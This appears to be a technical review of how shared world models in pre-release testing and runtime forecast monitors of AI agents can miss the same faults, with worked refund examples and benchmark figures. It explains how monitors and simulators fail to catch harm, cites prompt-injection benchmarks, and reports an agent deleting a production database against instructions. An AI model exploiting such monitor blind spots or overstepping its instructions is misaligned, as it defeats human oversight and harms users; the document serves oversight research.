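# Shared World Models in Testing and Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents: Do the Two Checks Fail Together?

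## What a shared world model is and why it matters for oversight

A world model is a representation of an environment that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out, for example by changing a database record, sending a payment or moving a robot arm. Engineers can write a world model by hand as a set of rules or train one on records of past events. The idea comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting (Zhang, Wald et al., *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, 2026).

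Developers can use a world model to check an agent at two points. Before release, they can let the agent act inside the model instead of in the real environment. After release, a monitor can use a world model to predict the result of each proposed action and block the action if that result is unsafe. When both checks depend on the same model, a single error in it can cause the test to miss a dangerous behaviour and the monitor to allow it. We don't yet know whether this happens often enough to justify using separate models.

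### The two checks and how they fail

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines a learned world model as W = (T, R, G) and estimates all three parts from data. T, the dynamics, predicts what happens next from an action and what has happened so far. R scores outcomes, and G supplies realistic tasks. Safety checks depend most on T, because even a correct scoring rule gives the wrong answer when T predicts the wrong outcome.

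Pre-deployment evaluation tests an agent before release, here often inside a world model. Testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether the agent's behaviour is correct or safe. This may be a person, a written rule, a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. Inside a simulation, the oracle can base its decision only on simulated consequences.

Passing such a test is weak protection on its own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. One was Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Developers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that observes the deployed agent and can warn, block or stop it. As Ferrando points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a monitor can prevent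 an effect only if it holds the operation back until it has a verdict. An alarm raised after the operation has run can at best prompt a repair.

A forecast monitor is a runtime monitor that uses a world model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent executes it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes the basic cycle. The monitor suspends the agent's tool call and predicts the next state by applying a transition function to the current state and the proposed call. It then checks the predicted state against a safety policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call and discards the prediction; otherwise the call runs. A surprise monitor acts after the call has run, comparing the model's prediction with what happened and reacting to large differences.

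Both checks look for faults, which are defects in the agent that lead to unsafe behaviour in some situations. A modelling error is a mistake in the world model. Modelling errors create blind spots, which are classes of faults that a check tends to miss because its model omits or misrepresents something. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a closely related problem, in which a failing system produces readings that look like those of a healthy one and no other signal flags the difference. The paper separates incidental blindness, where the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, from structural blindness, where no function of those signals could reveal it. Fixing incidental blindness takes one more rule or alarm, while fixing structural blindness takes a new source of information.

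A joint miss occurs when both the evaluation and the monitor miss a fault. One possible reason is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail because of one shared cause. Safety engineers have long worried about such failures because they can cancel most of the benefit of a second safeguard. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

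The usual engineering response is design diversity, which means building redundant components in different ways so that they are less likely to share faults. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws its lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives the example of a cooling failure in a particle detector that flow, pressure and temperature readings can each reveal. A dedicated safety system can then cut the power. Two checks that query the same world model lack this variety by default, because they rely on the same source of information.

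### The refund that nobody could reverse

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent has a fault that sometimes makes it pay a refund twice when a customer writes twice about the same order. The shop's world model contains a rule that the shop can reverse every refund within 24 hours. The rule holds for all of the shop's payment providers except one, which settles at once, so the shop cannot recover refunds sent through it.

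During the simulated test, the agent pays a duplicate refund. The simulated accounts team finds it that evening and reverses it, so the oracle records a harmless mistake and the agent passes. Some weeks after release, a customer of the instant-settlement provider writes twice, and the agent proposes a second payment. The forecast monitor predicts a next state containing a duplicate refund marked as reversible. It blocks only irreversible losses, so it lets the payment through.

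Both checks detected the duplicate refund but misjudged its severity for the same reason. More simulated tests would not have helped, since they would all have contained the 24-hour rule. A stricter policy of blocking every duplicate refund, reversible or not, would have let the monitor stop the payment despite the bad prediction. So a shared error makes both checks fail only when both verdicts depend on what the model has wrong.

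The example is simple, but this kind of error is realistic. Yang notes that simulations of computer systems approximate back-end mechanics such as payment processing without executing them, so an agent may struggle on the live system even when the simulation looks identical on screen. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) examines business software in which each customer's own rules determine what an action does, so the same update can set off different chains of events at two companies. The researchers trained language models to predict which database fields an action would change, and scored the overlap between predicted and actual changes from 0 to 100. On test data resembling the training data, two of the trained models scored 82 and 92. On unfamiliar database layouts and rules, both fell to about 40, even with the relevant rules in the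 prompt. When the researchers withheld the rules, all the models they prompted or trained scored between about 7 and 12. The study did not test any safety check, but it shows how badly a learned model can predict an action's effects when it lacks a local rule, such as the one about the instant-settlement provider.

### Three degrees of sharing

Two checks can share a world model without running the same file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of AI systems that write, protect and attack software, describes sharing as "graded, not binary" and breaks it into six dimensions, including training data, model lineage and the standard a check applies. For world models, three degrees of sharing cover most cases.

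The test and the monitor can share a world model by using the same simulator or the same set of trained weights. Every error in the model is then present in both checks, including accidental ones such as a coding mistake or a quirk of one training run. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are close to this case.

**Separate models built from the same data can share its gaps.** Suppose two teams each train a model on the shop's refund logs, which end before the shop signed up the instant-settlement provider. Neither model can learn about the provider from those logs. The teams will probably make different coding mistakes, so training separate models removes some common errors, but it doesn't fill gaps in the data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same problem among AI reviewers that vote on whether to approve an action. If two reviewers must both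 agree, and they query separate interfaces that read from the same database, corruption in that database is enough to make both approve something unsafe, even though the arrangement appears to require two separate failures.

**Separate models can encode the same written assumptions.** Here the teams share no code or data, but both have read in the shop's payments handbook that reversal is guaranteed within 24 hours. An audit of software and datasets would find nothing in common between the two models. Someone would find the error only by checking the handbook against the provider's actual terms.

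An enterprise software design in Tuan and Sanyal (2026), *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, comes close to the written-assumptions case. It starts from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's roles, regulations and constraints. An ontology is looser than a simulator, since it mostly states what ought to happen and predicts little. In this framework, it generates the test scenarios, serves as the oracle and supplies the safety properties that a proposed runtime monitor would enforce. A wrong reporting threshold in the ontology could put the boundary tests in the wrong place and give the monitor the wrong limit. To guard against circularity in their pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal compiled the checklist for judging the test suites from primary legal sources and withheld 30 per cent of the ontology's regulatory constraints from the scenario generator. These precautions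 protect the measurement of test quality, but in operation the tests and the monitor would still depend on the same ontology.

Two checks have fewer errors in common if they share only data rather than a model, and fewer still if they share only written assumptions. A particular error may still appear in both, as the 24-hour rule does in all three cases. Some evidence from AI agents also suggests that using different models does not eliminate shared failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents broke their requirements together. Even in the condition where their failures were least linked, with agents running in parallel on different vendors' models, the odds of one failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. This figure does not carry over to world models used as checks, because the agents in the study were doing tasks.

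### Which parts share the model

A world model shared by the test and the monitor is easily confused with one shared by the agent and the monitor. In the refund case, the agent need not have a world model. Its double payments could come from a badly worded prompt, and the 24-hour rule only hides the damage from the two checks. Suppose instead that the agent plans with the monitor's world model. Because that model marks every refund as reversible, the agent pays refunds before checking that the goods have come back, and the monitor allows them. The modelling error then both causes the fault and conceals it. A test on the real payment system could still catch the problem if it included the instant-settlement provider.

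Zhang and colleagues also describe sharing a world model between training and testing. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when tested in the same model. All these arrangements can occur together, and they call for different fixes. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of roles, never of a single component. A vendor's claim that a monitor is "independent" is of little use to a buyer unless it is clear what the monitor is independent of.

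### Why developers reuse one model

World models are attractive mainly because acting in the real world is expensive. Yang argues that this expense is the bottleneck for agents in fields such as robotics and scientific research, and proposes that agents do most of their training and evaluation inside a world model, with occasional real-world validation. In digital work a single action may be cheap, but an untested agent with access to live accounts could move real money or do something irreversible. Yang also acknowledges that agents may exploit quirks of the simulator, and calls for continually calibrating it against real logs.

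A developer who already has a world model has good reason to reuse it. A forecast monitor needs a next-state predictor, and the evaluation team already has one. Zhang and colleagues observe that conventional simulations take slow, specialist work to build, and that the scarcest ingredient of learned simulations is data that pairs actions with their results. A second model would need its own supply of that data. The most useful simulator for a particular product is often the vendor's own, because it depends on proprietary details of sensors, architecture and known failure modes. Another argument for reuse is that an agent should face the same standard before and after release.

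### Environment validity as an oversight question

The validity of simulated environments became an explicit topic in AI policy in July 2026, when Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published an issue brief by Zhang and colleagues. They argue that AI governance has so far addressed the content a system generates and the actions it has authority to take, and that world models add a third concern, the validity of the learned environment. They call an error in such an environment "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong", and warn that every system trained in it and every certification based on it inherits the flaw. They judge that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model for safety-critical use. The brief discloses that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that its co-author Fei-Fei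 Li runs World Labs, a company that builds world models.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turned the idea into requirements for a framework of AI principles. Whoever deploys a system must establish that the environment is valid for the intended use before relying on it. A shared model has two uses, testing and monitoring, so it must be validated for each. A refund simulator may be good enough for testing whether an agent answers customers politely and follows the returns procedure, but still be unable to tell a recoverable loss from a permanent one, which the monitor needs it to do.

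Both documents mainly concern physical settings, and both make policy arguments without measuring how often checks fail together. Because testing has limits, the brief proposes continued oversight after deployment through monitoring and incident reports. Incident reports describe real events, so they can expose a flawed world model, but only after something has gone wrong. A monitor that makes forecasts with the world model used in testing doesn't provide this correction.

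### The central question and what would answer it

An experiment could directly test whether sharing a world model between pre-deployment evaluation and runtime monitoring makes both checks more likely to miss the same fault, and by how much. It would vary only the sharing and hold everything else fixed. Researchers would insert seeded faults, which are known defects planted to see whether a check detects them, into one agent. They would then run the agent through two pipelines, one where the test and the monitor use the same world model and one where the monitor uses a separately built model of equal accuracy. To determine which faults do harm, they would run the agent in the real environment or in a replica that executes the real payment code. Finally, they would count the harmful faults that got past both checks in each pipeline.

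The two models must be equally accurate, because a less accurate second model could produce more joint misses simply by making the monitor worse. Experimenters who plant a modelling error, such as the 24-hour rule, can learn how it spreads through a pipeline but not how often such errors occur naturally in world models.

No published study appears to have compared agents whose two checks share a world model with agents whose checks use separate ones. Ghanem reports a similar gap in software security, where the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers from one model family fail together is still a hypothesis across all three roles. The available evidence consists of mathematical results about when checks fail together and experiments on related systems, such as independently written programs and language models that judge one another. This evidence can show that the danger is credible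 and roughly what it depends on, but not how many more faults would get past a real agent's two checks because they share a world model.

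## How a world model is used to test an agent

To test an agent inside a world model, evaluators give it a task and a first observation, such as a camera image or a customer's message. The agent chooses an action, the world model predicts what the agent would observe next, and the agent chooses its next action based on that prediction. This loop repeats until the episode ends, and then a judge reviews the record and gives a verdict.

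*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), a project later renamed WorldGym, writes this loop in symbols. A policy π, the robotics term for an agent's decision rule, chooses actions a based on the goal g and the observations so far, o. The world model T̂ generates the next observations from o and a, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a judge R̂ returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the average over many episodes estimates the policy's real success rate. The hats mark learned approximations, so the estimate can be wrong because the world model predicted the wrong events or because the judge misread what the model generated.

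*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot arm's policy in a world model. In each cycle, the policy receives camera views and returns a short run of joint movements. Software converts the movements into gripper positions, the world model generates the next video frames from those positions, and the policy receives the newest frame. Each episode covers 30 seconds. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then looks at one frame per second and scores the attempt from 0 to 5.

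The policy receives the written instruction, but the world model does not. One reason is that text prompts can bias a generated video towards what the words describe rather than what the actions would cause, as Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. Given the words "put the cup on the plate", a model might show the cup arriving on the plate whatever the arm did. Their model, HF-WM, therefore gets the same neutral sentence for every robot episode.

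### Closed loops and replays

The loop described so far is closed, because the agent reacts to what the model generates. If a simulated cup slips, the agent can try again. Evaluators can also test without running the agent, by giving the model a first observation and a list of recorded actions from which it predicts the whole episode. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, makes a similar distinction between action-conditioned rollout and closed-loop interaction.

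Replay works well for checking a world model because the actions are the same in both worlds, so any difference between the generated video and the real one comes from the model or from chance. It is much less useful for testing a new agent. Someone has to record the agent's actions first, usually by letting it act in the real environment, which a pre-release test is meant to avoid. A replay also can't show how the agent would respond to an unexpected result. In the refund example, it could show the consequences of a duplicate payment but not whether the agent would have stopped after seeing a warning.

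A closed-loop test can answer that question, but it lets errors build up. A small mistake in an early frame changes what the agent observes and so what it does, and after twenty cycles the agent may be in a situation that would never have arisen without the mistake.

### How well simulated results match real ones

Researchers usually validate a world-model test by running the same policies in the real world and comparing the two sets of scores. The commonest measure is the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is policy i's real success rate, yᵢ its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then

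r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, which can happen even when the simulated rates are wrong. For example, three policies with real rates of 40, 60 and 80 per cent and simulated rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent give r = 1.

Developers often only want to know which policy is best, so they can check how well the simulator ranks policies. One measure of this is mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there are none. It then averages these values over all policies. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises MMRV much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

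*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports one of the larger comparisons of simulated and real performance. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator to respond to commanded arm poses and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The test had five tabletop tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each closed-loop episode lasted eight seconds, and people marked it a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than those on the real robot.

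The team then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. Across the four kinds of change, the strongest policy's simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The full study used more than 1,600 real trials.

Jeon and colleagues compared their simulator with RoboArena, a public leaderboard built from real robot trials. They ran eight policies through 4,186 closed-loop episodes. The simulator's results correlated with RoboArena's at r = 0.989, and the two rankings correlated at 0.970 (Spearman's ρ). The evaluation took about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics chip or the equivalent.

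Some of that agreement depends on the marking scheme. When Jeon and colleagues counted only full successes, r fell to 0.901. The 0-to-5 scale does better partly because a policy gets credit for progress made before the simulation broke down. For instance, an attempt earns 3 marks if the object falls apart on screen when the gripper touches it. This is fair to the policy and sensible for ranking, but awkward for a safety test. Contact is when a robot is most likely to break something or hurt someone, and at that point the evaluator is giving marks for an outcome the model failed to predict.

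HF-WM came closest to the real success rates. Tu and colleagues tested it on six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, with 90 matched sessions for each, or 540 evaluations in total. The test was a replay in which the model received the first image and the policy's action sequence. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The MMRV came entirely from one pair of policies that the simulator tied, although their real results differed by one session in 90. Averaged over the six policies, that gap gives an MMRV of 0.002.

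These are good results for choosing between policies, but each rests on only six or eight policies, and the correlation depends on how much those policies' success rates differ. Even a crude simulator will correctly rank a policy that succeeds 10% of the time below one that succeeds 90% of the time.

### Errors that favour the agent

The Veo simulator underestimated success on ordinary tasks, and Quevedo and colleagues found the same bias in their world model. They used LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. Their world model had trained partly on episodes from a policy called OpenVLA, and it underestimated that policy's success rate on all four groups of tasks. On one group, it estimated 0.69, compared with 0.91 in LIBERO.

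The error changed direction when Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to the policy's actions, which produced behaviour unlike the training data. The least noisy policy succeeded in 9 per cent of LIBERO episodes, but the world model estimated 50 per cent. It estimated 12 per cent for a policy that never succeeded. The world model still ranked the three noise levels correctly. The samples were small and the uncertainty on each figure is large, but Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar. For a safety test, overestimating success is worse than underestimating it, because dangerous behaviour is often unfamiliar too.

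A likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Tu and colleagues tested several world models on 100 real successes and 100 real failures. They used a separate model to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared those with the actual commands. For the most accurate of the earlier models, the error was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. The researchers think the models drift towards outcomes that look like success even when the actions should lead to failure. In one example from their own model, the gripper let go of a cup and the cup stayed in the air.

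They reduced the problem by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper open too early, and rewarding the model for physically plausible results. The finished model's error was almost the same on successes (0.328) and failures (0.336), so training can reduce this bias. The failures were ordinary ones, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, which are common enough that hundreds of examples can be collected.

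Judges can also err in the agent's favour. In a manual check of about 100 episodes, Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored about one mark higher than people did, and sometimes passed an attempt in which nothing in the scene had changed.

### Language models that simulate software

For an agent that works on a computer, a language model can stand in for a terminal, website or software tool by writing the text that the real one would return, so the test doesn't need video. If the agent types a command to list the files in a folder, the model writes a list of files.

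*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, describes two models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate an agent's environment. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, phone apps and external tools. To test them, the team recorded leading AI agents working on nine existing benchmarks and kept the real environment's responses. In each of the 2,170 test items, the simulator receives the true history and the agent's next action, and has to predict the response. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real response and scores the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

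The best simulator averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The simulator scored 68.49 on software engineering but only 37.82 on web search, where the right answer depends on web pages that keep changing. These scores are marks on a scale, not percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities with every judge the team tried, so simulated responses tend to be more plausible than accurate.

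The marking rules are also lenient about details that were already in the environment, such as the contents of existing files. These need only be plausible, because no simulator could guess them, while anything that follows strictly from the agent's actions must match the real response exactly. This leniency is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it matters for safety. If an agent checks for a backup before deleting a database, the simulator may lose few marks for inventing one that the real machine lacks, even though the invented backup makes a disastrous deletion look recoverable.

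Scoring one response at a time also fails to show how a simulator's mistakes affect its later responses, because the simulator gets the true history at every step. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file called report.txt. Deleting the file may produce no output, but an attempt to open it many steps later should produce an error. A simulator that fails to record the deletion will go on showing the file.

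Their system, Trace2Env, keeps an explicit record of the current state and a library of rules and examples drawn from past interactions. They score its single responses on the same five qualities, and they add a longer test in which an agent works through a task in the simulation and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment to see whether they are still valid. This test is stricter because it exposes errors that build up over an episode. More actions remained valid with Trace2Env than with simulators that simply prompt a language model. However, a valid action can still be harmful. For example, a command that deletes the only copy of a file would pass this test because it works in both the simulation and the real environment.

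Language simulators have one clear advantage for safety testing: testers can create a rare situation as often as they like instead of waiting for it to occur. The Qwen team's simulator accepts written conditions, such as a machine with 2 GB of free disk space on which a large installation must fail halfway. Testers still have to think of the situation, and the model has to predict its consequences correctly.

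### A hazard in one of 200 episodes

A simulator can rank agents almost perfectly and still miss every instance of a rare hazard. Suppose the online shop compares six versions of its refund agent on the same 200 episodes, both in the world model and on the real payment system. One of the 200 is the duplicate-refund case with the instant-settlement provider. In that episode, versions A, C and E pay the refund twice. On the real system the shop loses the money, but in the world model the 24-hour rule makes the loss look reversible, so the judge passes the episode. Assume the world model is accurate about everything else.

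| Version | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Unrecoverable payments | Caught in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45.5% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 | – |
| C | 65% | 65.5% | 1 | 0 |
| D | 75% | 75% | 0 | – |
| E | 85% | 85.5% | 1 | 0 |
| F | 95% | 95% | 0 | – |

The simulation missed all three harmful payments, but the correlation between the two columns of success rates is still 0.9999, because one misjudged episode in 200 can move a success rate by at most half a percentage point. The MMRV is zero because the ranking is unchanged. If all six versions had made the same mistake, every simulated rate would have risen by the same half point and the correlation would have been exactly 1.

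Choosing versions with closer scores would not help much. With an otherwise perfect model, the hazard can only swap the ranking of two versions whose real rates are within half a point of each other, so the MMRV cannot exceed 0.005. In practice, the simulator's other errors would hide the effect. Even HF-WM's small average error of 2.41 points is nearly five times the hazard's entire effect.

The hazard may also be missing from the comparison. If it occurs in one episode in 200 and evaluators draw 90 episodes at random, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36 per cent. A harmful episode can also count as a success both in simulation and in reality. In one of the Veo study's scenes, the robot is told to close an open laptop with a pair of scissors on it, and it closes the laptop on the scissors. A judge who marks only whether the laptop is closed will pass the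 episode.

Jeon and colleagues report a high correlation that is especially easy to read too much into. They edited their starting images to look like nuclear facilities, mine tunnels, disaster sites and other places where real testing is impractical, then ran the policies again. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary robot trials, and no robot was tested in a mine. A simulator that changed only the scenery, without modelling any of the dangers specific to mines, could produce the same figure.

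In the Veo study, the researchers also looked for unsafe behaviour by running their strongest policy in generated scenes that contained a hazard, paired with an ambiguous instruction. Besides the laptop case, they found that the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the robot to touch a person's hand. They rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that a world model can reveal real dangers before anyone gets hurt. It gives little indication of how many dangers the model misses, because Choromanski and colleagues started from hazards that had appeared in simulation. To estimate that number, evaluators would have to start from hazards known to occur in reality and count how many the simulation reproduces.

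### Correcting the simulator with paired real trials

Evaluators who can afford some real trials can use them to correct a simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of situations in both worlds, measure how far the simulator is off on those pairs, and apply the difference to a much larger set of simulated results. With n paired situations and N further simulated ones, their estimate of real performance is

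μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σfᵢ

where Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one. The first sum covers only the pairs and the second covers everything. If the simulator scores 8 points too high on the pairs and averages 80 per cent overall, the corrected estimate is 72 per cent.

The method also gives a confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true average with a chosen probability. In one experiment, the team used 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations of a robot arm picking up various objects. Real and simulated scores had a 0.72 correlation, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the team's estimate of hardware savings, matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over a quarter more effort. In another experiment, the correlation was about zero and the simulations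 did not help. The simulator was a conventional physics program. The same calculation works just as well for a learned world model, but the team leaves measuring how closely video models match real trials pair by pair to future work.

This correction is valuable because it shows the simulator's bias and stops developers from trusting a large number of easily produced but wrong results. For rare hazards, however, it needs a large sample. If a hazard occurs in one episode in 200, 60 randomly chosen pairs have only a 26 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance takes 598 pairs. The correction is right on average over many repetitions, but a developer normally runs the method once. If the hazard is absent from the 60 pairs, the correction for it is zero, and if it appears once, the correction is 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than three times too large.

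The confidence interval remains valid in either case because it describes average performance, but an interval 0.16 wide is too coarse to reveal an effect of 0.005. The interval also covers only what is recorded in the real trials, so a score for task completion will not reflect a broken laptop screen.

Developers who suspect a particular gap can do much better by choosing real trials that test for it. A few test refunds through the instant-settlement provider would show that the 24-hour rule is wrong. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, concentrating real trials where the simulator and reality differ most. Evaluators would need some clue about where to look, such as a new supplier, a recent software change or a kind of situation missing from the training data.

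Correcting the average also leaves the world model itself unchanged, so a monitor that later uses the model inherits the 24-hour rule.

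## How a world model is used to monitor an agent

Engineers monitored running software long before anyone trained a world model. The classical method, runtime verification, checks a trace, a time-ordered record of what a system has done. Engineers write a formal property that every acceptable trace must have, and a monitor reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict on whether it has that property.

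A monitor can give three possible verdicts, because the trace is unfinished while the system is running. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the verdict as "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace would have the property, "violated" if no continuation could have it, and inconclusive otherwise. Later events cannot change a verdict of satisfied or violated.

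### One rule, two verdicts

The online shop in the refund example could write one of its rules as

□(unrecoverable duplicate → ◆approved)

The box means "at every step" and the diamond means "at this step or an earlier one". The rule is that the agent must never pay an unrecoverable duplicate refund unless someone has approved it. The monitor can't return "satisfied" while the agent is running, because the agent might break the rule later. It either reports a violation or stays inconclusive, and the shop treats an inconclusive verdict as permission to continue.

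The payment log contains lines such as "refund, order 71, £40, provider C", but no entry called "unrecoverable duplicate". Before the monitor can apply the rule, other software has to map each line to propositions, which are statements that are true or false at that step. Suppose provider C is the one that settles at once, and the log shows two refunds for order 71 and no approval. If the mapping includes provider C's real terms, it marks the second refund as an unrecoverable duplicate, and the verdict is "violated". A mapping that includes the 24-hour rule marks the refund as recoverable, so the same log and property produce no violation. Even a monitor that predicts nothing can therefore depend on a model of the environment, because the mapping contains one.

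Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much this mapping from tool names to types of action matters. They wrote five rules that require approval or consent before risky actions, such as deleting data or sending money. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. When the researchers varied only the mapping, the share of successful attacks flagged ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent. An early mapping treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing that and a similar mistake had raised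 detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

The recordings also lacked facts that the rules needed. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the rule "no risky action without approval" amounted to "no risky action". None of the three benchmarks the team examined recorded whether an action was reversible. A monitor that works from such records must get that fact elsewhere, and a world model already built for testing is a convenient source.

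Some verdicts also come too late to be useful. If the property requires the shop to recover every duplicate refund within 24 hours, the monitor may have to wait a full day to report a violation. A forecast monitor is meant to give a verdict before the agent pays the refund.

### Predicting an action before it runs

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecast monitor for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen and controls. In one example, an agent has to get a Python project running and proposes to change the operating system's own version of Python. The project would then run, but system tools that need the old version would break, and fixing them could require reinstalling the system.

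SafePred holds back each proposed action and sends it to a language model, which serves as the world model. The language model also receives the task, the current plan, the safety policies, up to seven earlier steps and a text description of the screen. It writes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the task, including whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate and explains why.

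A fixed rule converts the list of violations into a risk score r. If r is no higher than a threshold τ, the agent executes the action. If r is higher, the language model writes advice, the agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, and the check repeats, up to a set number of attempts.

In SafePred, one language model produces the prediction, the policy check and the advice in response to a single prompt. By contrast, Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps the predicted state separate from the policy used to judge it, which makes it easier to find out afterwards which of them was wrong.

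Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent powered by GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies rose from 87 to 99 per cent. On WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, it rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks on both, but the average time per task roughly tripled on OS-Harm. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes another forecast monitor, criticises using a language model to look ahead in this way because of its high cost per action.

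The main argument for forecasting is that it can catch delayed harm, but these results provide less evidence of that. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent complied in 93.2 per cent of them with no monitor and in all of them with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. They also acknowledge that overly optimistic predictions may fail to prevent long-term harm, which is how the monitor fails in the refund example.

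### Forecasts in four agents and two environments

A monitor like SafePred could make an agent safer because its forecasts are right, or because it interrupts the agent often. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They ran each agent in three settings. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own reasoning. In the "informed" setting, it could ask a world model about an action but was free to ignore the answer. In the "constrained" setting, a monitor checked each eligible action, blocked those with a high predicted risk and asked the agent to revise them, as SafePred does.

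The team tested four language models as agents in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of office-style workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and the table gives the percentage of runs that finished the task and passed every safety check. Each cell shows the scores for the no-prediction, informed and constrained conditions, in that order.

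| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe success in household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

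Compulsory checks raised workflow safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of them completed less of their work. In the household tasks, the checks helped only Gemini. Optional forecasts had no consistent effect in either environment.

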